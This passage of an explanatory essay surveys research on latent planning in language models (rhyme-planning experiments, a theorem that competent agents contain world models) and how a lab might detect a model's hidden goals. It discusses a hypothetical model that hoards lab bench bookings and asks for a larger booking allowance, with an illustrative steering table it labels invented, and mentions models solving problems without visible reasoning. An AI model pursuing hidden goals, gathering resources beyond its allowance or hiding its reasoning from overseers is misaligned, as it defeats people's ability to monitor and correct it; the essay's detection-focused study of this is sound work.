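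Rhymes gave a different result. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of the couplets with an exact rhyme. When the researchers weakened the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. There was little sign of backward planning, because the words in the middle of the new line made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the words in the old line did. The models mostly started a line with little preparation and looked back for the rhyme near the end, though the largest sometimes prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night".

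Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pre-training does little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" during training, the text still supplies the correct "an", and the model continues from there. A model trained by reinforcement on its own output must instead continue from what it wrote, including any mistakes. If this hypothesis is right, assessors should expect more latent planning in agents trained on long tasks than in these models.

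### Two disagreements about the rhymes

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen-3 family, and found signs of both forward and backward planning in all of them. They steered each model at the end of the first line, using the average difference between lines that ended in one rhyme and lines that ended in another.

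To test for backward planning, researchers took a finished second line of a couplet, deleted its last word, hid the first line and had the model complete the second line again. The rhyme came back more often than chance, as expected if the middle of the line had prepared for it. Similarly, when they steered a model's answer to a question from "eye" towards "heart", the model wrote "a" more often and "an" less often before the answer.

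The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of the line held any trace of the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the new middle suited the new rhyme better than the old middle did. They left the first line available to the model, and their rules for selecting rhyme features missed some. In both studies, planning was stronger in larger models. This suggests that small models prepare a little for the rhyme, and that this preparation becomes useful as models get larger.

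In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme, on average about eight tokens away, and did so better in larger models. But in ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from how common each word is.

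Ma and Rui then patched activations between pairs of prompts such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". If a patch works, a model that has read "fright" will finish with something like "appear". They tried this at the rhyming word and at the line break. These are the results for the largest model in each family when they patched every layer at once:

| Model | Rhymes redirected from the rhyming word | Rhymes redirected from the line break |
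|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching the best single layer at the line break redirected 63% of Gemma's rhymes. The 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because the test used only five pairs of prompts. Around layer 30 of this model, five small components copy the rhyme from the word to the line break, where the rest of the network reads it. Patching only the route through those five components redirected 57% of the rhymes.

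At the line break, the other two models contained information about the rhyme that a probe could read, but they did not use it. Someone using only a probe would have concluded that all three models had a plan at that point, when only one did.

The high figures in the middle column are harder to interpret. Replacing a model's activations for "fright" with those for "fear" is much like changing the word in the prompt, and any model that can rhyme will respond to that. An effect at the line break is better evidence of a plan, because the line break has no sound of its own. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the rhyming word worked in every model, while steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Their claim that planning is universal therefore rests largely on results at the rhyming word, where a plan is hardest to distinguish from ordinary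 reading.

### Why a competent agent must contain a world model

Experiments like these show what particular networks learned. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a result about any agent that is good at enough multi-step goals, however its developers built or trained it.

The proof relies on the agent's choices between goals. Suppose someone wants to know how often a mixing step works. They could ask the agent to try the step 100 times and let it choose between two goals: at most 30 successes, or more than 30. A competent agent will pursue whichever is more likely, and its actions will show which one it chose. By repeating this with other numbers, the questioner can find where the agent's choice switches. If it switches at about 40, the step works about 40% of the time. The questioner can learn this without access to the agent's weights.

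In the theorem, P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. A goal can have up to n subgoals in sequence, and it can offer alternatives, as in the example. The agent's failure rate δ means that its chance of achieving any such goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The choices of such an agent then determine an estimate P̂ for every action and state, with

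|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a step that works half the time and an agent with δ = 0.2, the estimate is within 0.11 of the truth if the agent can handle goals with 51 subgoals, and within 0.06 if it can handle goals with 201. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have learned more accurately how its environment works.

The bound is much looser for rare events. If an accident has a probability of 0.001, the error with 51 subgoals could be about 0.007, or seven times the probability, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about unlikely accidents.

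Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem implies that if an agent can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals, it has learned the information a world model would contain, even if its design is only a network that turns observations into actions. This undermines the common argument that a model-free agent can't plan because it has no world model. The proof needs competence at only a small set of suitable goals, but a system that does one job well may still fall outside the theorem.

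However, a system can contain this information without planning with it. The theorem also applies to an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and situation, although looking up an entry involves no search. Richens and colleagues state this limit. Their proof also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, which no agent in a battery lab does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that restriction.

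A second theorem, about agents whose goals always concern the result of their next action, gives some support to short-sighted designs. Even a perfect agent of this kind can make choices that reveal nothing about P, so it doesn't need a world model. It could still have one, for instance if its developer started from a pre-trained language model.

### From a few words to several months

The Sokoban agent and the theorem make it unreasonable to conclude that a system can't plan just because its design doesn't include a planner or world model. They don't show that today's language models carry long plans in their activations. In the best-established cases, the plans span only the distance from an article to its noun, or from a line break to a rhyme. None of these experiments found anything like a plan for a 40-experiment project.

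A model could follow a plan for months without storing the whole plan between calls. If it works out the same plan on every call, it needs only a note of the next step, so a few seconds of latent planning per call could be enough to carry out a long project. The lab could also read the model's written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute has reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes this evidence less reliable.

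Looking for a long plan inside a large model is still difficult. It requires the weights, which a lab that rents its model from a company usually doesn't have. Feature tools for open models above 8 billion parameters are rare. In the rhyme studies, researchers knew which word to look for, but a hidden goal might affect hundreds of ordinary decisions without ever being named. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a broader action, such as a particular recommendation, but few researchers have tried this.

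The battery lab could start with a goal that the behavioural tests have already made plausible. Suppose it finds a pattern in the model's activations that predicts bench-hoarding five steps later, and steers the model with it in 100 runs where no sample is waiting:

| | Asks for a larger booking allowance at step 2 | Books the bench at step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2% | 5% |
| Random pattern of the same size | 3% | 6% |
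| Pattern from the probe | 30% | 60% |

In these invented results, the pattern causes both the booking and the request that prepares for it, while a random disturbance causes neither. To check whether the request serves the booking, the lab could remove the cap on bookings and steer again. If the requests stop and the bookings continue, the model was requesting the allowance because the bookings required it. If the requests continue, the pattern may only be making the model mention the bench more often.

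If the lab finds no such pattern, it has learned much less. Bush and colleagues found the Sokoban plan because they guessed correctly that it would be stored square by square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel of their small network and still could not interpret 21 of them.
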